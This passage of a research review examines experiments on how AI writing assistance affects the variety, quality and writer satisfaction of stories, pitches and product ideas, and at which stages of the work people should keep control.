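The benefit may not be specific to AI. ChatGPT wrote its examples without seeing what the participants had said, so its ideas came from outside the conversation. The experiment did not test new ideas from people outside the conversation, which might have worked as well, though AI ideas are quicker to get.

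The effect of AI on variety therefore depends partly on how the team works without it. In a meeting where everyone hears everyone else, AI ideas might widen the discussion. If staff normally think alone and then pool their ideas, having them all start with the same AI system is more likely to narrow the pool.

### Paying people to be original

Participants in many of these experiments had little reason to make their work stand out. Doshi and Hauser, for example, paid no bonus for good or unusual stories. Someone who wants to finish quickly may be more willing to accept the first AI suggestion than a copywriter competing for an account.

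Jo and Raghavan registered their plans in advance and tested this in two trials with GPT-5 mini. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote 100- to 125-word pitches for a digital camera. Half the participants in each trial had an AI assistant, which they had to consult at least once but could otherwise use as they liked. The researchers also varied the bonus. Half the participants competed for a limited number of bonuses for the most original entries, and the other half earned one if they met a standard of technical quality, such as good organization.

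AI reduced variety under both kinds of bonus. In 19 of 28 tests based on embeddings, the AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than the unaided ones. The originality bonus recovered some of the lost variety, but people using AI still wrote less varied texts than people writing alone. Among people with AI, the bonus made the camera pitches more varied on six of seven embedding measures. In the smaller story trial, most measures also showed more variety with the bonus, but the difference could be due to chance.

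Most of the recovery seems to have come from people's own editing. Among AI users, 91% in the story trial and 83% in the pitch trial asked for at least one complete draft. By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the texts people submitted. In the story trial, the two bonus groups began to diverge about 12 minutes into writing, when many participants had moved from requesting drafts to revising them.

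People competing on originality also kept less of the AI's wording. Jo and Raghavan attributed each three-word sequence in a pitch to the AI unless the participant had typed it first. In the median pitch, 67% of the sequences came from the AI under the originality bonus, compared with 87% under the quality bonus.

Extra prompting seems to have mattered less than editing. Story writers competing on originality spent up to 50% more time composing prompts, without a matching gain in variety. Pitch writers barely prompted more than their counterparts, yet their texts became much more varied. The participants were ordinary users working under time pressure, so this result is weak evidence about carefully designed prompts. The analysis of editing is also exploratory. People chose how much AI text to keep, and those who kept little may have been more original to begin with.

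When people competed for the originality bonus, GPT-6 Luna rated the technical quality of their texts somewhat lower. Poorer writing doesn't explain the extra variety, though, because among camera pitches with the same quality score, those written for the bonus were still more varied.

Competition may account for part of the effect, because only the top entries could win the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard earned the other one. A manager who only asks for originality might see a smaller effect. Anderson and colleagues told all their participants to look for ideas that no one else would think of, but the ChatGPT users' ideas still overlapped more than those of people using the cards.

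The story trial is also relevant to the advice to keep people in charge of the early stages. All participants had up to five minutes to plan their story before anyone could use AI, yet AI still made the stories more alike. A few minutes of planning was evidently not enough to protect variety fully, though it may have helped somewhat. Jo and Raghavan had no group that planned with AI, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Some AI users may also have dropped their plan in favour of the AI's version, since nearly all of them went on to request a full draft.

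Experience with AI did not help either. In both trials, participants who kept more of the AI's text reported more experience with AI than those who kept less, and the researchers saw no substantial difference in how sophisticated the two groups' prompts were. A firm shouldn't expect variety to return just because its staff get used to the tools.

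## The Hosanagar and Ahn experiment on sharing a writing task with AI

In most of the experiments above, people could use AI largely as they liked. Hosanagar and Ahn instead told each participant which stages to do and which to leave to ChatGPT, so their results are direct evidence about how to divide the work. The final paper appeared in PNAS Nexus in November 2026, almost two years after the first preprint.

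### What the students did

The 285 participants were students in an elective course on emerging technologies. On the first day they took the same ten-word creativity test that Doshi and Hauser used, then wrote a 1,000-word story without AI in a session of 105 minutes. On the second day, after some training in writing prompts, they wrote a new story with ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three designs for the second story:

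- In the AI-led design, students asked ChatGPT for a list of story ideas, picked one, and had ChatGPT outline, draft and edit it. They could reject a result or reword the request, but they could not suggest anything of their own.
- Under human-led ideation, students found the idea and wrote the outline without ChatGPT. ChatGPT then did all the drafting and editing. Students could ask for another version but could not write sentences themselves or add new ideas.
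- In the copilot design, either the student or ChatGPT could start any stage, and the student could rewrite, combine or redirect whatever came back.

The AI-led design and human-led ideation differ only in who does the early stages, so comparing them is the clearest test of whether people should keep ideation. The copilot design also lets people draft and edit, but this may not have mattered much in practice, because the essays students wrote afterwards showed no notable difference between the groups in how they used AI for drafting.

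Most students seem to have followed the rules. In 80% of the essays from the AI-led group, students wrote that ChatGPT came up with the idea, and in 78% of those from the human-led ideation group, they wrote that they came up with it themselves. Some of the others may just not have mentioned who came up with the idea.

Four raters scored each story. Two were fellow participants, and two came from a paid pool of nine students at the same university who had taken writing courses or had similar experience. Experts and general readers can disagree sharply about AI prose, so the scores are a better guide to what a general audience would think than to what an editor would.

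### Time

Hosanagar and Ahn found no significant difference between the designs in self-reported total time. Across all three groups, the second story took 36% less time than the first. Students spent 69% less time drafting but longer editing. Everyone wrote the first story without AI, so practice may explain some of the time saved.

A finding of "no significant difference" is also consistent with a moderate difference. In Hosanagar and Ahn's preprint, copilot students saved about three minutes less than AI-led students, with a margin of error of about ten minutes either way.

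The designs differed in how much slower the slow writers remained. In the copilot design, students took seven extra minutes on the second day for every ten extra they had needed on the first. The figure was about three minutes in the AI-led design and zero under human-led ideation, where the student's own part was short.

### Quality

Hosanagar and Ahn compared quality using a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much each group's scores changed from the first day to the second, then compared those changes. This allows for one group happening to contain better writers, and for anything that affected every group equally on the second day, such as practice. The average scores for overall quality in their preprint illustrate the method.

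| Design | Day 1, without AI | Day 2, with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-led design | 4.92 | 4.77 | −0.15 |
| Human-led ideation | 4.90 | 5.04 | +0.14 |
| Copilot design | 4.77 | 5.03 | +0.26 |

The copilot group rose by 0.26 while the AI-led group fell by 0.15, a difference of 0.41. The figures differ slightly in the published analysis, which compares each student with their own earlier story. There, the AI-led design scored 0.43 points below the copilot design on the seven-point scale (p = 0.007) and 0.27 points below human-led ideation (p = 0.079). The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if the designs made no real difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The comparison with human-led ideation, which isolates the early stages, did not meet that threshold.

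The table shows that the copilot design and human-led ideation finished level. The copilot design looks better in these two figures because its students happened to start 0.15 points lower. Subtracting that whole gap probably overstates the benefit of the copilot design, because students' first scores only weakly predicted their second. A group that starts low partly by bad luck will tend to recover whatever design it uses.

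On the second-day scores alone, the other two designs each scored about 0.3 points higher than the AI-led design, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the spread in individual ratings. Both gaps are statistically significant, but this analysis counts each of a story's four ratings separately, which can make a gap look more certain than it is. Together, the results suggest that the AI-led design produced modestly lower-quality stories, with no detectable difference between the other two.

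The penalty came mainly from lower scores for interestingness and coherence. In the preprint's second-day comparison, stories from human-led ideation, which ChatGPT drafted from a student's outline, scored 0.30 higher than AI-led stories for interestingness and 0.46 higher for coherence. AI-led students complained that the plot drifted and that they had no way to correct it, which may explain the gap in coherence.

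AI-led stories were rated about as original as those in the other two groups, with scores within 0.06 points, even though they were much more similar to one another, as the next results show. A manager who tracked only originality ratings would have concluded that handing ideation to ChatGPT had no downside.

The AI-led design was also the only one in which any score fell significantly below the same students' unaided work. Interestingness dropped from 4.96 to 4.72 (p = 0.046). This result alone is weak evidence, because five ratings in each of three groups gave fifteen chances for such a drop.

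### Variety

Hosanagar and Ahn measured each story's semantic similarity to the average of its group, which gives higher scores than averaging the similarity between pairs of stories. In a large group, squaring the score gives roughly the pairwise average, which makes the results easier to compare with those of other studies.

They also had GPT-4o label each story with one or more of nine genres, and measured how alike the labels were within each group.

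| Design | Semantic similarity | Approximate average over pairs | Genre similarity | Genres per story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI (day 1) | 0.647 | 0.42 | 0.532 | 3.45 |
| Human-led ideation | 0.710 | 0.50 | 0.533 | 3.55 |
| Copilot design | 0.743 | 0.55 | 0.527 | 3.76 |
| AI-led design | 0.779 | 0.61 | 0.592 | 4.07 |

Semantic similarity rose with ChatGPT's share of the creative work, and the differences between groups were statistically significant. The increase was about half as large with human-led ideation as in the AI-led design, and about three-quarters as large in the copilot design.

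Human-led ideation therefore protected variety, but not fully. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East describes it as "approaching the variety seen in fully human work". That is true of genre, where human-led ideation matched unaided writing, but it overstates the variety measured by semantic similarity. Wharton's *How AI Shapes Creativity*, a summary of a panel discussion, makes the stronger claim that diversity "is preserved" when people generate the first ideas and AI helps to evaluate or refine them.

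The remaining half of the increase could have come from the drafting. ChatGPT wrote the sentences in these stories, so its prose may have made them look more alike even if the students' plots were as varied as ever. Rewording all the stories in one style, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with product ideas, would help to separate similarity in plot from similarity in prose.

AI-led stories each mixed more genres than those in any other group, but they were also the most alike as a group, because ChatGPT tended to offer everyone a similar mixture. If ten students each accept a story that blends fantasy, crime and science fiction, every story mixes genres, but someone who reads all ten will feel they have read the same story several times. Stories in the AI-led group leaned towards fantasy, mystery and science fiction, and away from young adult fiction and personal experience. One student complained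 that ChatGPT could produce "a wide variety within one genre but not actual novel ideas".

Part of the rise in genre similarity may have come from stories having more genre labels, since stories with more labels share more of them by chance. If all nine genres were equally common, going from 3.45 labels per story to 4.07 would raise the expected similarity between two stories by about 0.07, as large as the rise the researchers found. But Copilot stories also had more labels than unaided ones and were no more alike, so the number of labels isn't the whole explanation. Still, the semantic scores are the better evidence that AI-led stories converged.

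### Satisfaction, pride and partnership

Students liked the AI-led design least. In the second-day survey in Hosanagar and Ahn's preprint, students in the AI-led group rated their satisfaction with the writing process 0.68 points lower on a seven-point scale than students under human-led ideation, and 0.58 points lower than copilot students. They were also about 20 percentage points less likely to say they would work that way again. The other two groups did not differ significantly.

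Flexibility, meaning whether the process let students achieve what they wanted, showed the clearest change from the first day. It fell from 5.10 to 4.31 in the AI-led group, with no comparable fall in the other groups. But when Hosanagar and Ahn compared the changes between groups by difference-in-differences, they could not distinguish the gaps from zero. The evidence on satisfaction is therefore strong in comparisons of the groups on the second day, but weaker under difference-in-differences, the method the researchers trust most for quality.

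To find out why students felt as they did, the researchers had a language model code 270 reflective essays for ten themes, and a person checked a fifth of them. AI-led students expressed less pride in their stories than the other two groups combined (p = 0.0052) and less sense of partnership with the AI (p = 0.0025). Because testing ten themes raises the chance of a false positive, a common correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.005. The partnership result meets that threshold, but the pride result narrowly misses it.

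Surprisingly, the groups differed less in explicit complaints about losing authorship or a personal voice. Students under human-led ideation also complained, one saying of ChatGPT's draft that "it just didn't have my voice", but having chosen the story seems to have made up for this. AI-led students came up with neither the idea nor the sentences, and one felt "super removed from the content of the story".

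Figures from the students' comments need some caution because they can change a lot with the method of analysis. In the preprint, 29.4% of participants emphasized AI's help with creative tasks such as ideation. In the published version, which used a different model to sort a fuller set of reflections, 78.5% emphasized idea generation and creativity support.

### Stronger and weaker writers

The advice to give stronger staff more creative control comes from how the designs affected students with different baseline performance. Hosanagar and Ahn report that students who had written better stories on the first day did worse under the AI-led design than under the other two. Similarly, students with average or high scores on the creativity test wrote better stories when they took part in ideation and outlining.

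In Hosanagar and Ahn's preprint, students who scored one point higher than a classmate on the first day scored about 0.24 points higher on the second under human-led ideation and 0.21 points higher in the copilot design. In the AI-led design they scored only 0.09 points higher, which could be due to chance. Good writers kept a little of their advantage when they could contribute, but almost none when they could only accept or reject the AI's suggestions.

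That makes sense, since a good writer's ideas can't help if the writer can't contribute them. But the gap between 0.24 and 0.09 is about as large as its standard error, so these data alone can't rule out that good writers lost the same amount in every design.

The researchers also found that weaker writers improved most over their own first stories in all three designs. Some of this improvement would have happened without AI, because a student who had a bad day or harsh raters the first time would probably have done better on a second attempt. No group wrote twice without AI, so we can't tell how much. But the finding agrees with Doshi and Hauser's, which doesn't have this problem because they compared writers with and without AI on the same task.

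In the preprint, the researchers suggested that ChatGPT 3.5 could help a typical student but had less to offer the highest scorers on the creativity test. They gave it the test twenty times, and it averaged 85.7, with every score between 82 and 88. The students averaged about 82 but ranged from 65 to 95. This explanation depends on the model, and a stronger one might outscore every student.

"Stronger" here means the better writers in a technology class whose students mostly had little experience of creative writing, so the result may not carry over to professionals. Self-reported experience would have been a poor way to identify the stronger students, because those who reported more of it got slightly lower ratings on the first day. The experiment also does not show that matching designs to people works, because the researchers assigned designs at random rather than by ability. The published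 version recommends that managers tailor designs to people, but it lists tailoring as a question for future work.

### From the results to the advice

The experiment supports the advice to avoid a passive role in the early stages, but with a large reservation because its AI-led design was so strict. The students could not give instructions such as "set it in a hospital" or "lose the twin brother", which even a creative director who otherwise leaves everything to AI can give. One student wrote, "I struggled to redirect the storyline without giving it ideas/examples/nudges". This rule, rather than letting AI go first, caused some of the frustration and perhaps some of the incoherence. The published version calls the design a cautionary case and leaves open whether looser, more iterative workflows have the same drawbacks.

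The rule probably also made the AI-led stories more alike. Dozens of students were using the same model, and because they couldn't put any ideas into their prompts, the prompts would have been very similar. The AI-led result is therefore close to a worst case for variety, since a firm could give each writer a different setting, theme or customer to start from.

The experiment tested only the first of the two options in the diversity advice. It did not test the second, which is to train and prompt AI systems for more varied output, because everyone used the same model and had the same prompt training, and the researchers compared no prompts designed for variety. Support for this option has to come from other research. Terwiesch and colleagues, for instance, found that giving the model varied, task-relevant starting points worked as well as having people guide it.

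Every student wrote without AI on the first day, so the experiment can't show how much of any change between days was due to ChatGPT. This weakens the claim of a 36% time saving and, to some extent, the comparison of variety with and without AI. It doesn't affect the comparisons between designs, because all three groups wrote in the same order.

The setting limits the advice in other ways. The students took part for course credit and weren't competing for a client or a prize. Jo and Raghavan's later trials suggest that people who compete on originality rewrite more of what AI gives them. Each student also produced only one story, so the experiment can't show whether human-led ideation improves the best of several ideas. Hosanagar and Ahn say that separating the stages may be less useful when later work substantially shapes the creative direction, as it does in much design and film editing.

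### How the claims changed before publication

The published version is more careful than the preprint. In the preprint, Hosanagar and Ahn wrote that all the designs reduced completion time, and they did not list task order as a limitation. In the published version, they claim only that times were similar across designs, and they explain why the saving may not be due to AI. They also presented weaker writers' larger gains as one of three main findings in the preprint and called their main conclusion "broadly generalizable". In the published version, they say the empirical claims need direct testing before anyone extends them beyond a single session of short-story writing.

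The main statistical test also changed. The preprint tested quality mainly by comparing second-day scores, and by that measure both human-led ideation and the copilot design were significantly better than the AI-led design. The main test is now difference-in-differences, under which only the copilot design is significantly better. It is therefore less certain that people who kept responsibility for ideation wrote better stories, as the managers' article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East says.

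The recommendation on variety, that organizations retain significant human involvement or else train and prompt AI differently, is word for word the same in both versions. The researchers added some conditions around it, including limiting it to work that has separable stages.

### Whether the results outlast ChatGPT 3.5

Hosanagar and Ahn acknowledge that newer models may change the results, but argue that the relative effects of the designs are less likely to change than the absolute ones. They are most confident about satisfaction, which they attribute to a basic human desire for agency, judgment and ownership. They compare it to the IKEA effect, people's tendency to value things more when they helped make them.

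The argument is doubtful for quality. It would hold if a better model improved every design equally, but a model that is better at finding ideas helps most in the AI-led design, where it supplies them, so the gap could close or reverse. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues supports this doubt, since adding a person helped where people were better than AI and hurt where AI was better. Students called the stories ChatGPT 3.5 wrote "generic" and "flat", and an advantage over that model is weak evidence of an advantage over the models of December 2026.

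The argument is more plausible for variety. Stories become more alike when many people accept what the same model offers, and a model can get much better at writing while still offering everyone similar material. GPT-5 mini's first drafts in Jo and Raghavan's trials were still much alike. But the size of the gap between designs could depend heavily on how developers train the model, and other researchers have since run similar comparisons with newer models.

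One survey result in the preprint supports the researchers' view on satisfaction. All the students used the same model, yet the AI-led group rated ChatGPT's help about half a point lower than the other groups did. People seem to think less of a tool when they can't steer it. But some of the AI-led students' complaints were about bad output, which a better model would reduce. A writer might also be prouder of an excellent story led by AI than of a mediocre one built on their own outline. The survey followed a single session, so it can't show whether professionals would still mind AI leading after six months, or would mind it more.

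## Later experiments on which stage people should keep

Hosanagar and Ahn did not test having AI supply the ideas and people write the text, nor did they give their students a list of ideas to screen. Four other experiments cover these cases. Their results conflict on whether people should plan the work or finish it, and on whether they should use AI early. The results consistently show that people who only approve or comment on AI's work add little variety.

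### A person at one stage of an AI chain

In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Chenyi Li and colleagues split short-story writing into six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Each story passed along a chain, with a different person or a fresh copy of GPT-4 Turbo (an old model by December 2026) doing each stage. Some chains were all human and some all AI. In the others, people did one kind of stage and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The researchers planned 24 chains for each arrangement, six on each of four writing prompts.

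Readers without expertise rated the all-AI stories more creative than the all-human ones, at 5.10 versus 4.35 on a seven-point scale. But the all-AI stories were much more alike. In two separate chains, for example, GPT-4 Turbo wrote about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for losing his daughter.

| Who did the work | Diversity | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| People at every stage | 0.53 | 100% |
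| People revised, AI did the rest | 0.401 | 62% |
| People planned, AI did the rest | 0.358 | 49% |
| People wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.278 | 26% |
| People reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.214 | 7% |
| AI at every stage | 0.19 | 0% |

The last column shows how far each arrangement moved from the all-AI level towards the all-human one. One sentence of the paper gives both 0.401 and 0.214 for reviewing, but the other results show that 0.401 belongs to revising. The 49% for planning is close to Hosanagar and Ahn's result with ChatGPT 3.5, where human-led ideation avoided about half of the rise in similarity.

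Revising looks better than planning in this table, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The comparison also gives revising an advantage, because two people worked on each revised story, one at each of the chain's two revision stages, while only one person worked on each planned story. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the amount of human participation as fixed.

The model's settings may also have made the all-AI stories more alike. The researchers used a fairly low temperature, which limits how much chance affects the model's choice of words, and started every run from the same random seed. When they reran the all-AI chains with a higher temperature and new seeds, the stories varied more, though still less than the all-human ones. The percentages may therefore overstate how much people would add to a better-configured AI system.

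Creativity ratings differed less between the mixed chains. Stories with human reviewers averaged 5.33 and stories with human revisers 4.54, but differences among the mixed chains could be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. Human revisers probably reduced the AI's advantage with these readers.

### How later stages wear variety away

Stories planned by people and stories drafted by people were about equally varied at the draft stage. AI revision then reduced diversity by 0.04 in the human-planned stories and by 0.076 in the human-drafted ones.

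Li and colleagues used another model, Grok 4.6, to label revisers' changes in the all-human and all-AI chains. GPT-4 Turbo mostly kept the story it received. About 44% of its labelled changes were paraphrases, and another 10% added detail to existing elements. People more often removed part of the story or changed that part's role, for example by cutting an ending in which the heroine falls from a cliff and having another character catch her instead.

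This probably explains why a human plan lasts better than a human draft. The plan sets the plot, which the AI tends not to change. People who wrote the draft worked from an AI plan, so the plot was already partly the AI's. More of what made their drafts distinctive may have been in the wording, which the AI then replaced.

AI isn't the only cause of this loss of diversity. In the all-human chains, diversity fell by 0.11 between the draft and the final version, more than in either of these mixed chains. Some of that loss may have been worthwhile. One writer ignored the prompt, which was about an AI waking into consciousness, and wrote about a young man asleep on a bench. The next person made the story fit the prompt, and so more like the others, by turning the scene into the AI's first experience of having a body. Its creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

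### Comments, approval and selection

Human reviewers could comment on a story but couldn't change it. GPT-4 Turbo then revised the story but, according to Li and colleagues, usually used little of the advice. After each round, the reviewed stories were not significantly more varied than the all-AI ones. Reviewers also enjoyed their work less than the people who wrote drafts did.

Hosanagar and Ahn found much the same when they allowed students only to accept or reject ChatGPT's work. People limited to this can choose only from what the AI produces, so if they all get similar output, careful choosing won't make their results very different from one another.

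Li's experiment is better evidence about advice that an AI can ignore than about instructions it has to follow. A creative director's comments may have more effect than those of Li's reviewers. A comment such as "Move it to a hospital and make the hero a nurse" is a late planning decision, and if the AI carries it out, it should add variety much as a plan does. Newer models may also follow such comments more faithfully than GPT-4 Turbo did.

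The opposite arrangement, in which people come up with the ideas and AI chooses among them, seems to do little harm to variety. Salas and Hosanagar tested it in the cartoon caption experiment that MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East summarizes, in which AI generated captions, selected from captions that people had written, or did both. AI reduced variety when it generated the captions, but Hosanagar and his co-authors write that variety stayed comparable to that of people working alone when AI only selected them.

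"Comparable" may hide a small loss of variety, since the description of the article's chart puts all three uses of AI above people working alone in similarity. The article doesn't give effect sizes, the number of participants or the AI model, so the loss could be anything from trivial to noticeable. Some loss is plausible because an AI system that selects from a human list adds no ideas but may consistently favour the same kind. If ten teams each gave it a varied list and it tended to pick puns, all ten could end up with a pun.

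AI increased the number of captions and their average quality, and both increases were largest when AI generated and selected the captions. The contest had the same trade-off between quality and variety as Li and colleagues' story chains.

Wharton's summary of Hosanagar's research recommends leaving "scaling, editing, or selection" to AI. Li and colleagues' results suggest that editing should be considered separately from selection, because an AI editor can rewrite everything that made a text unusual, whereas an AI that selects a caption doesn't change its wording.

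### Who writes the final text

Nguyen and colleagues, whose formula for partial adoption appeared earlier, divided the work into finding ideas, drafting and finishing. They gave participants two very short tasks. One was to propose a one-sentence scientific hypothesis, for instance about why stars were disappearing one by one from the night sky. The other was to write a story of three to five sentences using three given words. The main AI system was Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model. The researchers collected about 50 texts per task for each arrangement.

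Variety was higher when people wrote the final text, even if the ideas came from AI. When Qwen supplied ideas and people drafted and finished the text, the hypotheses were more varied than those of people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less varied. Variety was lower on both tasks when people supplied the ideas and Qwen did the writing, and lowest when Qwen worked alone.

In a separate check on two of the hypothesis tasks, three people sorted sets of 20 answers into groups with the same or nearly the same hypothesis. The single model here was GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. The mixture drew on ten open-weight models, each given a persona (an invented character whose perspective it should take).

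| Who supplied the ideas | Who wrote the answer | Distinct hypotheses per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| People | People | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | People | 7.7 |
| Mixture of models and personas | Mixture | 7.2 |
| Mixture of models and personas | People | 8.5 |

GPT-5.4 produced fewer than two distinct hypotheses in 20 answers, so it still repeated itself despite being much newer than ChatGPT 3.5. Yet people who started from its ideas produced as much variety as people who started from scratch. The differences between the four varied arrangements are small and, with only two tasks, could easily be due to chance.

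Ashkinaze and colleagues found that AI examples can increase variety, which fits this pattern because their participants also had to write their own ideas. Doshi and Hauser's writers did too, but their stories became slightly more alike. Together, these results cast doubt on the advice that coming up with ideas is the most important work for people to keep.

A laboratory experiment by Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian points the same way, though it concerns performance rather than variety. They found that asking AI for ideas affected people's performance mainly because they later used more of the AI's wording in their text. Once the researchers accounted for that, asking for ideas had a negligible effect of its own. Participants chose how much AI wording to use, so this is weaker evidence than random assignment would give.

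#### What a mixture of models adds

In their main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues also replaced Qwen with a mixture of five models, again with personas. The mixture raised diversity most when AI did everything, by 0.44 to 0.46 on a scale where unaided people score 1. When people supplied the ideas and AI wrote the text, the gain was 0.13 to 0.18. When AI supplied the ideas and people wrote the text, the change ranged from a loss of 0.02 to a gain of 0.08.

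When AI wrote the final text, both the personas and the extra models mattered. The personas contributed somewhat more when AI also supplied the ideas, and the extra models contributed more when people supplied them. A firm that wants AI to do the writing therefore has good reason to use several models, but a firm whose staff write from AI ideas may gain little from doing so.

#### What people's writing costs in quality

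Nguyen and colleagues asked members of the public whether each text was usable and how creative it was, then multiplied the two ratings. Their figures for GPT-5.4 on the hypothesis tasks imply that answers taken straight from the AI scored about 60% higher than unaided people's answers. AI drafts that people finished scored about 20% higher. Answers that people wrote from AI ideas scored only about 7% higher, so nearly all of the AI's advantage disappeared when people did the writing.

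When participants could choose whether to accept these kinds of help, half of those offered the AI's answer copied it, 53% of those offered a draft finished it, and 67% of those offered ideas used them. Variety almost exactly matched what the researchers had predicted by mixing texts from people who had no choice. Quality was lower than predicted in all three groups, and in the group offered ideas it was slightly lower than for people working alone. Variety may therefore be easier to predict than quality when staff decide for themselves whether to use AI.

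### Planning or finishing

Hosanagar and Ahn advise that people keep the early stages. Nguyen and colleagues' results favour keeping the writing, and Li and colleagues' results give some support to both. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The amount of detail one side hands to the other may matter more than text length, which doesn't explain the result on its own. Li and colleagues found no relation between a story's relative length and its contribution to diversity (a correlation of −0.004). Nguyen and colleagues told the AI to give ideas as phrases of three to five words. Someone who receives a phrase like "a drifting dark cloud" still has to invent most of the hypothesis. Li and colleagues' writers received a full AI plan, with a target length of 100 to 200 words. Even before AI revised them, their drafts had a diversity of only about 0.35, well below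 the all-human level.

Short AI suggestions may therefore barely reduce variety, while a detailed AI outline may cause much of the loss by itself. Doshi and Hauser's three-sentence ideas fall between the two. However, this inference rests on comparing experiments that used different models and tasks, and none of them directly varied the length of the AI's ideas.

The same reasoning applies to how much detail people give the AI. Li and colleagues required human plans to be at least 60 words and suggested that people describe the main characters and the central conflict. A theme or a slogan leaves the AI more to fill in, so an outline is probably safer than a one-line idea if a manager wants human planning to protect variety.

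In Li and colleagues' data, the number of AI stages after the person's contribution explains much of the gap between planning and revising. Stories with a human plan had a diversity of about 0.40 at the draft stage, the same as the final stories with human revisers. Their diversity fell below that level only as AI revised them. If the work had stopped after one AI draft, planning would have preserved as much variety as revising, with one person instead of two.

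Nguyen and colleagues also found some loss of variety when people supplied both the ideas and the draft and Qwen only finished the text. But their instruction let Qwen edit or adapt the draft freely, and Li and colleagues asked every reviser to make the story more creative. A firm that asks AI only to fix spelling and grammar should lose less variety, though neither experiment tested this.

The choice also depends on how much a firm values variety relative to quality. Li and colleagues put both on a common scale and varied their weights. Human reviewing was best when variety had less than about 20% of the weight, human planning from 20% to 50%, and human revising above that. Having people write the draft was never best. The cut-off points depend on the researchers' scale and shouldn't guide a real budget, but the order is useful. On these results, a firm that cares mainly about the quality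 of single pieces has little reason to keep people at any stage except review.

That conclusion depends on who judged the work and who did it. The raters in both experiments were members of the public, and Chakrabarty and colleagues' trained readers liked prompted AI prose much less than general readers did. Li and colleagues' writers were online participants paid $3.25 for about 20 minutes. An experienced editor revising an AI draft could add variety without making the draft worse, and might well make it better.

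The choice of stage can also depend on staff time. In Nguyen and colleagues' main experiment, people who finished an AI draft saved time compared with working alone. Those who came up with the ideas and wrote the draft saved almost none, although their texts received higher quality scores.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues tested an obvious arrangement for an agency, in which a person plans the work, AI drafts it and the person revises the draft. This would keep the human plot, and AI would not rewrite the person's words at the end.

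### AI before and after a team's screen

Huang and colleagues' findings also conflict with the advice to delay AI until people have had their ideas. In their study, teams did better when they used AI early, provided they still had to choose among the ideas afterwards.

The researchers put 444 students into 148 teams of three and asked each team to combine two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map, into one or more products. Teams had 15 minutes to search for ideas, 15 to select and develop the best ones, and 10 to check the result. Each team had access to DeepSeek V3.2, a model from late 2025, on one of five schedules. Four specialists, two from industry and two doctoral researchers, rated the proposals without knowing which schedule each team had followed.

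| When the team had AI | Rated creativity | Ideas before the screen | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 2.10 |
| During selection only | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.63 |
| During search only | 4.88 | 19.8 | 2.87 |
| Throughout | 4.87 | 12.5 | 2.50 |
| During search, with a warning against overreliance | 4.71 | 13.6 | 2.24 |

Teams that had AI before the screen scored 0.36 points higher than teams that had it after, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations (p = 0.018). Both groups had the AI for the same length of time and sent it a similar number of requests. Teams that had AI after the screen did not score detectably higher than teams without AI.

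The effect remains significant under the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers chose in advance, but narrowly misses the usual threshold under stricter corrections. Each of the four raters scored the early-access teams higher. The researchers also gave the AI different instructions at each stage, asking it to produce as many ideas as possible during search and to refine and evaluate during selection. Those instructions could therefore explain part of the benefit of early access.

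#### The three costs of arriving late

Huang and colleagues' model compares a team that receives AI ideas before the screen with one that receives them afterwards. Suppose a team has n ideas of its own and keeps the k best. AI supplies a more ideas to the early team. The late team has already screened its own ideas, and it adds r AI ideas without comparing them with the rest. Write M(N) for the expected average quality of the best k out of N ideas, and μ for the quality of an average idea. The early team's advantage is:

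early − late = [M(n + a) − M(n)] + r/(k + r) × [M(n) − μ] + [h(B/k) − h((B + β)/(k + r))]

The first bracket is the benefit of choosing from a larger pool. If a team keeps two ideas from four, their expected quality is 0.66 standard deviations above average. If it keeps two from twenty, the figure is 1.64, a gain of almost one standard deviation.

The next term is the quality lost by mixing unscreened ideas with screened ones. If the late team adds two average ideas to its chosen two, half of its portfolio is average, which lowers the expected quality by half of 0.66, or 0.33.

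The last bracket concerns development. B is the time available, β is the extra development that late AI help makes possible, and h converts effort into quality. If a team develops four proposals instead of two, each gets a quarter of the team's time rather than half, so AI would have to double the team's effective time to make up for that.

In the model, a team might also skip the comparison because, late in the session, the time it takes is better spent on development. If the team expects some credit for each extra proposal, it keeps the new idea without comparing it. Huang and colleagues had told teams that quantity would count a little, so this might happen less when a client asks for exactly one proposal.

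#### What the teams did

The data support the first term best. Early access raised the number of distinct written ideas from about 4 to about 20, which the teams then cut to about three proposals. The researchers calculated that choosing from 20 ideas instead of 4 should add 0.46 points to rated creativity. The early-access teams scored 0.49 points higher than the teams without AI.

The close match may be partly luck. The calculation assumes that teams pick the best ideas without error and that the ideas are independent. But about 19 of the 20 ideas came from one AI system, so their quality may well have been correlated, which would make the pool less useful than its size suggests.

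There is less evidence that late access did active harm. The late-access teams scored no lower than the teams without AI, and their proposals were no less developed. They replaced their earlier ideas more than they added to them. Only 5% of the text they submitted matched anything they had written, discussed or received before the screen, compared with 22% for teams without AI and 71% for early-access teams. Late access mainly meant that they missed the chance to choose from a bigger pool of ideas.

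During selection, late-access teams used 29% of their requests to ask for new ideas, compared with 11% for teams that had AI throughout. Both groups had the same instructions and 15 minutes. The teams that had AI throughout already had plenty of ideas and mostly asked for help developing them. Giving teams AI from the start and leaving it on therefore did no harm.

Teams were also less likely to discuss late AI suggestions than early ones. Only the person who asked could see the AI's reply, and 9.6% of the late output went into the submission without anyone first sharing it in the team chat, compared with 3.9% of the early output. A team could reduce this by requiring staff to show colleagues any late AI idea before adding it. Huang and colleagues' model predicts that this rule would recover part of the lost quality, but they did not test the rule.

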